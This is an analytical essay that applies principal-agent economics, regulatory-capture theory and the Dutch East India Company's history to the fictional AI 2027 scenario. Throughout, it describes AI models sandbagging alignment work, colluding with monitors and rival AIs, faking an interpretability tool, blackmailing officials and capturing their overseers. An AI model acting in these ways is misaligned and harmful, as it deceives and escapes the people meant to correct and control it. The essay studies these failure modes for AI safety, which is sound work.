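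Employers deal with hidden types by screening, which means finding something that the two types respond to differently. For example, only the seller of a sound car can afford to offer a warranty, because the seller pays if the car breaks down. A copy has nothing of its own to lose, so OpenBrain needs a screen that doesn't depend on the copy's choices, and Agent-3 finds one. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, their performance on some alignment tasks improves. Noise should make a model that is doing its best do worse, but it might help one that is using part of its ability to do the task badly. This is the most telling evidence in the scenario, though it can still be dismissed as one of the many oddities of AI models. The company also has probes that detect thoughts of deception inside the network, but they are prone to false alarms.

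Rauba and colleagues consider two AI safety terms unnecessary. They classify "covert subversion", in which a model secretly works against its overseers now, as hidden action, and "deferred subversion", in which it behaves well to win trust that it will use later, as hidden type. They concede that the line is less clear than in economics, where hidden type comes before the contract and hidden action after it. Since nobody signs a contract with a model, they suggest treating public release as the moment of hiring. This doesn't fit the scenario, because OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 and the damage happens inside the company. If the scenario has such a moment, it is when OpenBrain first lets the model do research, but the company keeps retraining its models, so in effect it repeatedly hires a slightly different employee.

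Copying also changes how the risk of disloyalty is distributed. A firm that hires 1,000 people, each with a 2% chance of being disloyal, can expect about 20 disloyal employees and 980 who might report them. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 2% chance of being disloyal, there is a 98% chance that none of the copies are disloyal and a 2% chance that all of them are. The expected number is the same, but if the copies are disloyal, there are no loyal copies to report them, unless their different contexts are enough to turn some against the others.

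### Who really decides

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished the right to decide from actual control in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a manager has the right to choose one of several projects, some of which would be disastrous. She finds out which is best for her with probability E, and her subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability e. If she knows, she chooses. If only he knows, he proposes a project and she approves it, because his choice is likely to suit her better than a blind guess. If neither knows, they do nothing.

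She decides a share E of the cases from her own knowledge, and he decides a share (1 − E) × e from his. If E is 0.05 and e is 0.95, she chooses in 5% of cases and nothing happens in another 5%. He chooses in the remaining 90% or so, although she could overrule him every time.

She has good reason to let this happen. Suppose that his favourite project also suits her with probability a, and is useless to her otherwise. Her expected payoff, as a share of what she would get if she always had her best project, is then E + (1 − E) × e × a, which is about 0.86 if a is 0.9. If she rejected everything he proposed, she would get 0.05. Even when a is only 0.5, she gets ten times as much by approving. She should start refusing only if his proposals would harm her on average.

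OpenBrain's executives go through something similar over the summer of 2027. They are sceptical of Agent-3's strategic advice at first, but defer to it more as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. The capture view concerns how people in that position come to serve the system they oversee.

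The 5% figure can mislead because it gives every decision equal weight. The Oversight Committee's single vote on Agent-4 matters more than a million choices about code. Human researchers brief the committee, and in the slowdown ending a 6–4 vote is enough to stop Agent-4. Formal authority still matters a great deal if the people who hold it can tell which few decisions they need to make themselves, but they may depend on the agent for that judgment too.

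Aghion and Tirole's manager also knows the value of a. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that this assumption is unrealistic for AI systems. In their model, the principal is unsure both how good the agent's judgment is and how far its values match hers. They prove that she should hand over every kind of decision only if she expects near-perfect agreement, meaning that even after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would rank any two options as it does. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less agreement. Most people, for example, rely on a doctor's medical judgment even if the doctor gives them less time than they would like.

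Herrmann and colleagues add a third factor, reach. A capable agent has options the principal lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, so it gets into situations she would never have faced. Delegating to it can therefore be a mistake even if it would handle each of her usual problems better than she does. Their proofs assume that the principal and the agent are perfectly consistent reasoners, and they admit that neural networks may not be.

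OpenBrain moves from limited to nearly unlimited delegation without ever deciding to. The copies write code in March, advise on strategy over the summer, run the company's cybersecurity by September, and then design their own successor. Each step may be reasonable given the ones before it. But the evidence that justified trusting the copies with code, where mistakes show up quickly, is of little help in deciding whether to trust them with the design of Agent-5.

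### Who watches the monitor

An employer who can't watch her staff can pay a supervisor to do it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Tirole asked what happens if the supervisor and the worker make a deal. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker is slacking and can either report it or hide it. If hiding it is worth S to the worker, and a fraction k of whatever he gives up reaches the supervisor, the most his bribe can be worth to the supervisor is k × S. The rest is lost because people rarely pay such bribes in cash, and a favour is usually worth less to the supervisor than what the worker gives up to do it. The employer therefore has to offer the supervisor more than k × S for a report. If hiding the proof is worth 100 to the worker and half of the bribe's value reaches the supervisor, the supervisor's reward must exceed 50.

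The supervisor may also want the proof to disappear for reasons of his own, perhaps because the worker is his son. If he values concealment at 80, the reward for reporting the proof must exceed 80 without a bribe, and 130 if the worker also offers him 50. The reward must also be something he wants, and a bonus may not tempt him if he would rather keep his son out of trouble.

Several times in AI 2027, one model monitors another model or the network. This monitoring sometimes works, and when it fails, the reasons differ. In February 2027 a copy of Agent-1 that monitors traffic notices the Chinese theft of Agent-2 and raises the alarm. It has nothing to gain from silence, and the evidence, an unusual data transfer, is easy to recognise.

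Nobody bribes Agent-3 when it monitors Agent-4, and it reports what it finds, including the effect of the noise. But it can't read Agent-4's vectors, and Agent-4 knows exactly how to look good to it. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, Agent-3 often can't read the proof it has, so a higher reward for reporting would do nothing.

When Agent-4 monitors Agent-5, the monitor understands much more but has a strong reason to keep quiet. Agent-5 exists to serve Agent-4, so Agent-4 is like the supervisor with a son on the staff. OpenBrain could offer Agent-4 more chips or a promise not to shut it down, but Agent-5's success would bring it those things and much more, and it wouldn't have to rely on the company's word. Suppose Agent-4 values that success at 1,000 and gives it a one-in-ten chance if nobody interferes. Concealment is then worth 100 to Agent-4, and OpenBrain would have to offer more as Agent-5's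 chances improve.

The race ending uses all these monitors at once. Agent-2 and Agent-3 would report a plot by Agent-5 but can no longer recognise one, and Agent-4 could recognise it but is part of it. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system, and by 2028 its own copies are among its monitors.

All of this depends on Agent-4 knowing that its successor is loyal to it. If it were unsure, it would have a motive to report anything suspicious, just as OpenBrain would. In the scenario, Agent-4 has no such doubt because it solves the alignment problem.

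### How large can the losses get?

In 2019, economists and AI researchers argued about whether any of this could end in catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano started the exchange with *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways people could lose control of AI without a sudden coup. In one, machine learning gets very good at reaching goals that people can measure. It reduces reported crimes when they wanted it to prevent crime, and it makes them feel sure of things when they wanted to know whether those things were true. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for them to do so.

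In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These do well on almost any test, because doing well helps them gain influence. If people then give more power to whichever systems seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy. Christiano compares the checks on such systems to an immune system, which works only as long as it is better informed than what it fights. Once the systems can outthink humans, the checks must themselves be automated, and they may then start seeking influence too.

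Agent-3 resembles the systems that pursue measurable goals, and Agent-4 resembles the influence-seekers. Christiano wrote mostly about AI deployed across the whole economy, but he expected the same problems to appear inside a single AI lab if progress were fast enough.

The economist Robin Hanson thought that this contradicted a large body of research. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) argues that agency losses normally grow in proportion to the value of the work. If every amount in the gold mine example were ten times larger, the miner's rent would rise from $33 to $333, but the employer's expected profit would also rise from about $1,433 to $14,333, so she would still gain by hiring him. Hanson adds that economists already assume perfectly rational agents, in effect infinitely smart ones, and still usually find modest losses. He asks the reader to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps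 a king or queen, who needs managers for the estate, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer managers to choose from.

Drawing on the agency literature, Hanson lists conditions that make agency problems worse, and several of them describe OpenBrain. They include agents whose information and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can coordinate easily. Copies that share a memory nobody else can read would seem to meet all these conditions. We can therefore expect larger losses than usual, but we can't tell how much larger, and Hanson could fairly reply that such losses may still fall far short of the end of the world.

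*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) surveys the dispute and includes Christiano's answer. He agrees that the rents might be quite ordinary, but he worries that they would all go to AI systems, making those systems collectively rich and turning them into a competitor. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. But people also care about their share of influence over the future, which can shrink while they get richer.

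Carlier and Davidson therefore conclude that the principal–agent literature neither supports Christiano's story nor refutes it. Economists measure what an agent gains from a job but don't study how the agent uses those gains afterwards. If a worker saves up his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, no economist would count her loss as an agency rent.

This distinction matters for OpenBrain. Suppose Agent-4 diverts 1% of its copies to its own purposes. OpenBrain would lose 1% of their work, which most employers would gladly accept. But 1% of 300,000 copies is 3,000 superhuman researchers, compared with about ten humans working on alignment. Hanson is right that the rents may stay in proportion, but those 3,000 copies could be enough to build a successor loyal to Agent-4.

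Carlier and Davidson also consider how competition might keep rents down. If several agents could do the same job, the principal could hold an auction and choose the one that needs the least extra pay. AI systems should be easy to make compete because they are easy to copy. Such auctions work between different models but do much less between copies of one model, because 300,000 bidders that share a goal and can communicate have no reason to undercut each other.

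Hanson expects clear signs of trouble before it is too late to act, according to a summary of a September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*. OpenBrain has such signs in AI 2027. A month before Agent-5 goes to work, it has the noise result, the probes and a memo from its own researchers, but in the race ending the committee still votes to continue. A reader who finds that vote implausible has a good reason to agree with Hanson.

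### Wages, resignations and courts

Economists built their models for people who work for pay in countries with courts. AI copies differ from such people in several ways, not all of which favour the copies.

Copies don't draw a salary. Carlier and Davidson think this matters little, because computing power could replace money, and the rent would then be chips that the copies use for themselves. But developers can also use training to try to change what the model wants, whereas an employer's bonus only makes hard work a way for the miner to satisfy existing wants. LaCroix considers this the main difference between the two cases. People arrive at work with values of their own, whereas an AI system has only the objectives its makers give it, so conflict arises because nobody can specify those objectives completely. If that is right, a developer has an enormous advantage, like an employer who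 could decide what her staff enjoyed.

AI 2027 disputes how long the advantage lasts. Once a model has learned to say what its trainers want to hear, further training may barely change its real aims. From then on, reward serves only as an incentive, and perhaps a poor one, because a model trained to score well may not care about the score itself. Rauba and colleagues defend the economic approach by noting that developers train models to optimise an objective, which makes models fit the theory better than people do. But a system of bonuses works only if a model trained to maximise a score also wants to maximise it, which is a large assumption.

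In most principal–agent models, the principal must offer at least what the agent could get elsewhere. A copy cannot resign or take another job, so the developer seems to have all the bargaining power, but the copy's alternatives improve with its abilities. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and survive there. Agent-4 could presumably do better, and it stays because OpenBrain is about to let it design Agent-5. It is like an employee who has a better offer, unknown to the employer, and is waiting for this year's bonus.

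Most of the models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. Hanson's child monarch is safe only if someone would stop the managers from keeping the estate. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, so having a clever protector did not help Edward. Many other child monarchs grew up to rule, so this case is little evidence of how often protectors take the throne.

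Carlier and Davidson believe that contracts with AI systems would be enforceable while the systems are about as clever as people, or if people can use powerful AIs to enforce them. They add that people who found they couldn't enforce a contract would promptly stop using the AIs. OpenBrain has reasons not to stop promptly. Its safety team asks to shelve Agent-4, but its rival is two months behind and the evidence is circumstantial. LaCroix describes a related problem, non-verifiability, in which the principal may see what the agent did but be unable to prove it to a third party such as a court. The safety team is in roughly this position before the Oversight Committee. Even with a clear verdict, OpenBrain would have to enforce it through shutdown or retraining. Shutdown doesn't trouble individual copies, and both methods depend on computer systems that Agent-4 helps to secure.

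Kolt, a legal scholar, argues that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are allowed, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents. For human agents, the common law fills such gaps with rules, including a duty of loyalty. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to do the same for AI, with rules that make agents more visible and settle who is liable for harm. He writes about assistants that work for customers. A court could help such a customer, but it would probably learn about Agent-4 too late.

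Hanson is right that economists assume perfectly rational agents. They also usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take but can't see which one he chose, and this assumption matters most. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature, asked several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

The gold mine example shows what happens without this assumption. Suppose the miner can buy a little gold for $20 and plant it in a poor seam to make it look like a good one, and the employer does not know about this trick. With a $100 bonus on offer, he idles, plants gold whenever he finds nothing, and always collects the bonus. His expected gain rises from about $33 to $87. The employer still expects $1,000 from the mine, as she did when he idled on a fixed wage, but she now pays $100 out of it, so she is worse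 off than if she had offered no bonus.

Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave them a grimmer version in which the principal rewards an AI for cutting carbon dioxide but hasn't thought of a chemical reaction that would cut it by indirectly killing everyone. He suggested that economists seldom write such models because the conclusion follows so directly. Carlier and Davidson agree, and expect to learn little from adding this kind of ignorance to the theory, since the result would depend entirely on which actions the economist assumed the principal had overlooked.

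OpenBrain's safety team is better prepared than the mine owner. It knows about sabotage, suspects hidden loyalties, and has built tests for both. But Agent-4 is better at AI research than anyone on the team, so it is likely to find some options the team hasn't thought of and therefore can't design an audit for.

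## The capture view: an overseer that comes to serve those it oversees

An overseer is captured when she comes to see matters as the party she oversees does. *AI 2027* uses the word for what Agent-4 tries to do to OpenBrain, borrowing it from some fifty years of argument about how regulators go wrong and how anyone can tell. OpenBrain's safety team still wants an honest model and would act on proof of sabotage as soon as it had any, but most of the people above it gradually lose interest in looking for it. Better audits help an overseer who wants the truth and can't find it, but they do little for a captured one, because she will read the results in the overseen party's favour.

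### How an industry gets the regulator it wants

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers have linked him with it ever since.

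Stigler's argument explains how an industry can beat a public that has far more votes. American limits on oil imports cost buyers of petroleum products $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. That was too little to make anyone study import quotas, let alone campaign against them, while a refiner had millions at stake. A politician who opposed the quotas would therefore make rich enemies and win very few votes. She might try to unite the opponents of oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, but Stigler doubted that such a coalition could keep anyone in office.

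Industries offer votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, in return for these favours. They often prefer protection to cash, because any newcomer to the industry would claim a share of the cash. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found looser ones where the average rail journey was longer. Trucks of that period couldn't compete over long distances, so railways in those states had less reason to object to them.

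Something similar happens in AI 2027 in July 2027. The other American AI companies realise they can't keep up and press the government for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain. They fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. This is the scenario's closest match to Stigler's theory, and both sides are human companies.

Stigler had less to say about information. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in a journal in 1991) extended Tirole's model of the supervisor and the worker to a firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. Suppose a company can do a job for $80 million but claims that it costs $100 million, and Congress pays a fixed price based on what the agency reports. If the agency finds proof of the true cost, it can show Congress or pretend that it found nothing, which would be worth $20 million to the company. Laffont and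 Tirole thought outright bribes were uncommon, but that the company could return the favour in subtler ways, such as hiring officials when they leave the agency, befriending them, not criticising them in public, or helping the politicians on whom the agency depends.

The remedy is to reduce what the company can gain from the agency's silence. If Congress reimburses whatever the company spends, the company gains nothing by overstating its costs. But it also has no reason to keep them down, so Congress gets an honest agency and a less efficient company.

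At OpenBrain, the most valuable thing Agent-4 could gain from its overseers' silence is the right to design its own successor. The safety team tries to prevent this by proposing that Agent-3 design a transparent but less capable system instead, but the company's leaders decide that the loss of capability would be too great.

Capture can also happen without payment. According to *A Theory of Soft Capture*, the evidence for bribery and for "revolving doors" between agencies and industry is scarce and inconclusive, and a model based on what information reaches the regulator is more intuitive. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss describe what James Kwak, a contributor to the book, calls cultural capture. Officials who deal with an industry every day pick up its assumptions and vocabulary until they find it hard to imagine handling a problem any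 other way, and they may not notice the change.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal", that it satisfied the public's demand for control, and that the commission would lean further towards the railways' view as it got older.

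### What counts as proof

Writers on regulation have quoted Olney's letter for decades as evidence that the railways captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. They complain that people call agencies captured on evidence that may suggest a motive but doesn't show that capture happened.

Their own definition requires that the industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

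- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Stigler instead thought that scholars should infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American case of capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. By Stigler's account, it had not let in a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the airlines' efforts caused the Board's behaviour.

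Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard will miss some real cases of capture, and accept this because they believe that false accusations are much more common. ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and politics, adds that nobody has settled on the measurements or warning signs of capture. A historian who fails to call a real case capture does little harm. But for a company deciding whether to let Agent-4 design its successor, a missed case could be far worse than a false alarm, so it would be reasonable to act on much weaker evidence than Carpenter and Moss want.

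### Agent-4 and the company

In September and October 2027, the Agent-4 collective tries to capture OpenBrain's leadership. It makes itself indispensable to the company while sabotaging the research that might expose it. In the race ending, when humans ask it to explain its work, it gives needlessly confusing answers.

This resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules or their enforcement. Stigler's railways wanted more regulation because it limited competition from trucks, whereas Agent-4 wants less. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who hires lobbyists to remove rules and lawyers to find clever readings of the rest.

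OpenBrain has a clear interest in a model that follows the Spec, but its policy moves away from that interest. After the 6–4 vote in the race ending, the company makes quick fixes, including a change to the Spec and a little retraining, that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. The safety team keeps writing urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

It is much less clear that Agent-4 caused this. The noise experiment and the probes suggest both intent and action, but OpenBrain's leaders had their own reason to continue, because they feared losing to DeepCent. The chief executive pretended to be neutral and proposed a compromise that let the company continue at almost full speed. Even if Agent-4 had only worked hard, the committee might well have voted the same way. Agent-4 did keep the evidence against it circumstantial. But a factory that hides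 its waste pipe from an inspector has evaded her without capturing her, and most of Agent-4's conduct up to the vote was also evasion.

OpenBrain also differs from an ordinary regulator because it profits from what it oversees. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service collected the government's oil royalties and inspected offshore rigs for safety. The government split up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when commentators were calling it a rubber stamp for BP. An overseer in that position can become lenient without any influence from the industry because stopping the work costs it money, and OpenBrain had this weakness before Agent-4 existed.

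### Agent-5 and the Oversight Committee

From November the captor is Agent-5, which captures first the Oversight Committee and then much of the senior US government. The committee is a weak overseer from the start because the leaders of the company it oversees sit on it alongside government representatives.

Agent-5 has access to OpenBrain's email and internal messages, and it works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project and what would make the committee trust it more. It then prevents the damaging evidence from appearing and supplies the reassuring kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of a fake tool for reading a neural network's thoughts, which gives accurate results on every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. OpenBrain leaves most of the monitoring to the outclassed Agent-2, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than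 Agent-5 and it is hard to justify spending more on a less intelligent model.

Agent-5 also gives excellent advice. By December most people with access talk to it for hours every day, and within a few months many senior officials would find losing it as disabling as losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Officials who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do. It trades favours too, for instance by mentioning that a certain senator is interested in something and might support its plans in return. As a last resort, it might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it is extremely sure it won't be caught.

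AI 2027 claims that its plot would work without superhuman persuasion, even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and its members had China, the voters and unemployment to worry about. Stigler's point about concentrated interests applies well here. Agent-5 cares about one question, its own freedom to act, which is only one of many the committee has to consider.

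In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency knows more than Congress and can hide what it knows, but it can't fabricate proof. The Oversight Committee, by contrast, doesn't know the truth, so it has nothing to hide. Even if Congress offered its members a fortune for an honest report, they would sincerely say that the tool had found nothing wrong. Information and a shared outlook account for nearly all of the capture, so the case is closest to soft and cultural capture.

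An investigator would have trouble meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. A few critics notice that Agent-5 seems to play down arguments for doing anything against its interests, but this evidence is circumstantial, and most people dismiss the critics as conspiracy theorists. The fake tool would prove intent if anyone exposed it, but it behaves correctly in every case that a human can check. And since the committee believed in the project before Agent-5 arrived, a defender could say that Agent-5 didn't change anyone's mind.

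Carpenter and Moss also call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or an entirely new system. This distinction works well for something like an airline cartel, whose passengers overpay every year. In the scenario, 2028 brings extraordinary growth, weekly medical advances and generous support for people who lose their jobs. Someone weighing harms and benefits that summer would conclude that any capture was weak and that modest reforms would do, but two years later almost everyone is dead. Measuring the harm so far can't reveal the danger from a captor that has every reason to behave well until it no longer needs permission.

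### A bureau that advises on its own budget

A regulator is outside the firm it regulates, but the copies work inside OpenBrain and draft much of what its leaders read. This makes them better placed to become a shadow bureaucracy, an informal organisation that makes the decisions the official one appears to make. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the leaders can keep formal authority and sign every order while choosing among options that the copies wrote.

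Budgets are a natural place to look for capture, because Agent-3 advises OpenBrain on how to divide its resources, including the chips that Agent-3 runs on.

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, developed a theory of this kind of conflict of interest in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, prestige and power tend to grow with it. The bureau's sponsor, usually a legislature, doesn't know what the service costs to provide. The bureau knows this and how much the sponsor values the service, so it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a set amount of service for a set budget. The sponsor accepts any offer that leaves it no worse off than having no service.

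Suppose OpenBrain is deciding what percentage of its chips should run copies. Call that percentage Q. The first percentage point is worth about $100 million to the company, and the value of an extra point falls by $5 million with each point added. Every point also takes chips away from experiments worth $70 million. (These numbers are invented so that the best answer matches the 6% that OpenBrain uses in the scenario.)

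- Best for the company: 100 − 5Q = 70, so Q = 6, and the company gains $90 million.
- Most the copies can get: 100Q − 2.5Q² = 70Q, so Q = 12, and the company gains nothing.

The copies get exactly twice the efficient share, and this holds for other numbers as long as the value of an extra point falls in a straight line and the cost of each point stays constant. The company should stop when one more point isn't worth its cost, but the bureau can go on until the average point isn't worth its cost, and the average falls half as fast. The one exception is if chips were so cheap that extra copies became worthless before the bureau had doubled. The bureau would then stop growing at that size, because the sponsor wouldn't pay for more.

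The bureau's power depends on what happens if the sponsor refuses. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal made this point in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). If a refusal would leave 3% of OpenBrain's chips running copies, the company would accept any proposal up to 9%, because it gains $67.5 million at either share. If a refusal would leave the share at 6%, it would reject any increase. An adviser therefore benefits when refusal looks disastrous. OpenBrain's executives already believe that refusing Agent-4 would hand the lead to China, so Agent-4 can benefit from that belief without encouraging it.

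Niskanen's critics disputed both the motive he gave officials and his assumption of a passive sponsor. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974) that a manager cares about the money left over after costs, which she can spend as she likes, and Niskanen later accepted much of this. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials gain little from a bigger budget and would often rather run a small, interesting office close to the centre of power. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that legislators can conceal how much they value a service, or demand prices for several quantities before choosing one.

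Copies have no salary or prestige to protect, so any urge to expand would have to come from training. Training gave Agent-4 both a drive to gain power and a competing drive not to waste chips.

The scenario's figures don't show a bloated bureau either, since the share of OpenBrain's compute that Dean allocates to running AI researchers, 6%, doesn't grow during 2027. A collective that likes doing research would rather use the chips for experiments. Both the collective and OpenBrain's executives would want the company to have more chips, and they would disagree only about what the chips were for, which a budget would not show.

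The idea of control over the options is therefore more useful than Niskanen's prediction about size. Even that idea matters less by mid-2028, because Agent-5 then has complete control over OpenBrain's computing power, while Niskanen's bureau still has to ask its sponsor for a budget.

### The Dutch East India Company's servants in Asia

The Dutch East India Company is an example of an organisation that lost control of its own distant staff. Its 1602 charter gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia, and seventeen directors ran it from the Dutch Republic. From 1619 a governor-general and his council managed the Asian business from Batavia, now Jakarta. By the 1750s the Company had about 25,000 employees in Asia.

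In *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996), the sociologist Julia Adams analyses the Company as a chain of delegation from the Dutch state to the directors, from the directors to Batavia, and from Batavia to trading posts across Asia. The people at each link had their own interests. Employees earned modest wages and traded on the side in goods that the Company claimed for itself, such as textiles and opium. The directors repeatedly banned this private trade, but employees often owed their posts to relatives and patrons, so the official who should have reported a smuggler might be his father-in-law or business partner.

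The directors learned what was happening largely from long letters that the governor-general and council wrote to them, so the people under suspicion prepared the evidence. The directors also looked for other sources, and in 1684 they appointed Hendrik van Reede to investigate corruption in the Company's posts in India and Ceylon. He was still investigating when he died at sea in 1691. Towards the end of the 1680s they also began to appoint law officers who answered directly to them instead of to the local governor, but some of these officers took up private trade too. In 1745 the authorities in Batavia made the private network official by setting up an Opium Society, in which senior employees could buy shares.

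Adams thinks the directors' control weakened because employees gained an alternative to the Company, not because of private trade alone. For a long time the Company owned nearly every route by which an employee could ship goods or send a fortune home, so even a dishonest employee needed it. This changed in the eighteenth century as the English East India Company expanded in India. English merchants would buy a Dutch employee's goods and move his money to Europe, so he could get rich without his employer. The Dutch state took over the failing Company in 1796, but the employees weren't solely to blame, since the war with Britain of 1780–1784 had also cost the Company ships and trade.

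Distance made oversight harder. *Dutch-Asiatic Shipping in the 17th and 18th Centuries*, by Jaap Bruijn, Femme Gaastra and Ivo Schöffer, shows that the voyage to Batavia took about eight months on average and the voyage home only a little less. A letter and its reply therefore took around sixteen months, or longer if either missed the season's fleet. In July 1619 the Dutch and English companies made peace in London, but the news didn't reach Asia until the following spring. In the meantime, in October, Dutch ships captured several English ones off Sumatra.

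Agent-4's copies think at 50 times human speed, so a week of human deliberation gives them almost a year to think, which is longer than the voyage to Batavia. A committee that takes ten days to answer a question is about as remote from Agent-4 as the directors were from their governor-general. For Agent-5, at 200 times human speed, a committee that took two and a half days would be just as remote.

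The comparison exaggerates the copies' freedom. A governor-general could fight a war while he waited for instructions, but the copies still have to wait for their experiments to finish. OpenBrain's leaders are also in the same country as the chips and can order the copies to wait. By August 2027 officials and the company have agreed to an emergency shutdown system for the datacenters, whereas the directors in Amsterdam could not stop Batavia within the hour. In both cases, though, people far behind events judge them from reports that the overseen party wrote. OpenBrain's problem is worse in this respect, because the directors could at least read the letters.

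The Company's employees had quite different motives from Agent-4's copies. The employees wanted to go home rich. They had careers to lose and rivals who might denounce them, and each had to get his money back to Europe, which gave the directors a place to intervene. None of this applies to a copy. Agent-4 wants a loyal successor, and Agent-5 looks like a success for OpenBrain until the end, so the kind of audit that would catch an employee's unexplained wealth would find nothing odd.

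Rival interest groups are missing too. When railways lobbied against trucks, farmers who owned trucks lobbied back, and legislators heard both sides. The Oversight Committee has no comparable second source among its monitors. The one rival able to see what is going on, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2, makes a deal with Agent-5 to support each other against the humans. Laffont and Tirole warned that pressure from several interest groups may add up instead of cancelling out. The English merchants in Bengal had no reason to report the Dutch smugglers either, since they were buying the goods. In Adams's account, though, the outside partner loosened the directors' grip, whereas Agent-5 has most of what it needs before it finds a partner.

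## The single-actor view: one agent in many copies

On the single-actor view, Agent-4's 300,000 copies may be closer to one person doing 300,000 things at once than to a group of people. Employees of the Dutch East India Company envied each other's posts and sometimes denounced each other, but on this view OpenBrain can't expect the same of its copies. Comparing them to a company's staff, or to an industry capturing its regulator, therefore makes them sound weaker than they are, because human organisations lose much of their strength to their own members.

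### Factions, careers and leaks

OpenBrain's human staff show this weakness when they spy, leak and protest, and no copy of Agent-4 does anything comparable in the race ending. In January 2027 about 250 people, 200 from the company and 50 from the government, know what Agent-2 can do. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, they already include several spies, some of them coerced. The government wiretaps employees and catches the last spy in August. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and when the White House considers replacing the chief executive, employees protest until it backs off.

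If each of 250 people has a 1% chance of leaking a secret within a year, whatever the others do, the chance that nobody leaks it is 0.99 to the 250th power, or about 8%. Copies of one model would instead either nearly all keep the secret or nearly all leak it.

Copies of the same model can behave differently because models choose their words with some randomness, and at this scale even rare differences matter. If one copy in 100,000 accidentally reveals something on a given day, 300,000 copies produce three slips a day. A misaligned model may therefore have such slips even if none of its copies dissent, though a slip helps OpenBrain only if someone notices and understands it.

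Copies also have no careers to argue over. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend using "Agent-4" in the singular on the grounds that the collective has far fewer factions than any human organisation, but they don't claim it has none.

### Copied managers and copied clans

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, takes the idea further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which imagines a future Google staffed entirely by AIs. Today Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about the company from filtered reports because nobody could personally supervise some 200,000 employees. In Patel's version, copies of an "AI Sundar" replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every change to the code. Patel claims that this firm would have no internal principal–agent problem, since every employee would want only the firm's success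 and have the judgment to pursue it. He gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

Patel also explains merging, which AI 2027 mentions but leaves vague. In his example, a central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared vectors or direct changes to its weights. A human chief executive can't absorb the memories of the managers she hires.

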